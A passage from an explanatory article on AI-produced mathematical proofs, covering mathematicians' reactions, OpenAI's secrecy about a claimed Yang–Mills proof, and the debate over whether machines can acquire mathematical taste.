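Gowers found that taking repeated differences of the nth powers always ends in a constant row of n!, which for cubes is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. He got no further with Fermat, but the discovery was his own. The story is also evidence against the medalists' fears, because Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, and Gowers still learned from it as a child. But a doctoral student needs an unsolved problem for a thesis, and Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician in Bengaluru, told The Indian Express that young researchers had had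 little time to adapt.

Others welcome the results. Kontorovich wrote that a person who had proved the release's result on the Riemann hypothesis would get an instant Fields Medal, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. De Moura told Superinteressante that many mathematicians are going through a kind of grief, and compared them to people good at mental arithmetic when the calculator arrived. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, makes a fuller case in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He writes that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, so a verified machine proof adds to their tools. He also argues that if a celebrated problem turns out to be easy for a machine, that is a discovery about the problem, and that when there are more proofs than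 anyone can absorb, people have to think harder about which ones deserve understanding.

In the same post, Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, also criticizes the declaration. He agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but points out that universities and journals have rewarded published results for decades. In his view, mathematicians can hardly blame machines for efficiently producing what their own institutions reward. Woit accuses OpenAI of exploiting the same weakness by grabbing as many of the credits as it could. Both can be right. Mathematicians could change what they reward, but not in time to help someone who finishes a doctorate this year, and OpenAI could have released its results more slowly without losing much.

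Secrecy makes it harder for mathematicians to decide what is worth pursuing. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had solved part of another Millennium problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Nobody outside that committee can yet judge the proof's ideas.

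### Can a machine learn taste?

People who think machines could acquire mathematical taste can point to how mathematicians acquire it. Students learn taste, such as a preference for ideals over sevenish numbers, from their teachers, from reading, and from seeing which of their own ideas lead somewhere. Much of this has left written traces. A model can read nearly every published paper, including the introductions that explain why a problem matters, and can learn which definitions survived and which vanished. Machine taste could even improve on ours. Almost nobody read Grassmann's book carefully when it appeared in 1844, but a model could have. In Go, professionals at first took one of AlphaGo's moves against Lee Sedol in 2016 for a mistake, and later studied it. The Indian Express reports that several Chinese institutions have begun to build models for generating conjectures.

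Mathematical ideas are hard to evaluate because they have no equivalent of the final score in Go, or get one only after decades. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, introducing an interview in *Terence Tao*, makes this point about astronomy. Copernicus's theory at first made worse predictions than the one it replaced, and scientists kept it for reasons they still can't state well enough to train a system on. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, Tao told Patel that AI has made ideas almost effortless to produce, so evaluating them is now the bottleneck.

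On the opposing view, more data wouldn't be enough, because the value of a theorem depends on what people want from it. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describes human understanding as the product of mathematical work, and theorems and proofs as what is left over from it. An explanation has to suit its recipient, and one that helps a reader with a small working memory may be useless to a machine that can hold a thousand cases at once. Even Nguyen, who welcomes the machines, says that understanding is relative. If he is right, even a model that perfectly predicts what mathematicians will admire depends on their standards and will have to change whenever those do. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said at Stanford that understanding can't be outsourced, although he expects people to outsource much of their thinking within a few years.

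The two views conflict less than they seem to. Models can probably learn to predict much of human taste, since the 2025 studies already found some agreement, and good predictions would help people sort through thousands of machine-made conjectures. But people still have to decide whose taste to predict. A physicist who needs a bound on turbulence and a teacher who wants a proof for undergraduates would rank the same theorems differently, and data on their preferences would not show which ranking to use.

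AI systems are beginning to produce definitions. *-Cohesive Rings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, introduces an algebraic concept that its author credits largely to an AI system, while acknowledging that a person guided the system and picked the best examples. The author gives a 95 per cent chance that by 2030 a reasonable pure mathematics journal will publish a paper on a topic chosen by an AI, with proofs written mainly by people. Such a paper would be better evidence of machine taste than agreement with ratings, because mathematicians would have spent months working on the machine's choice.
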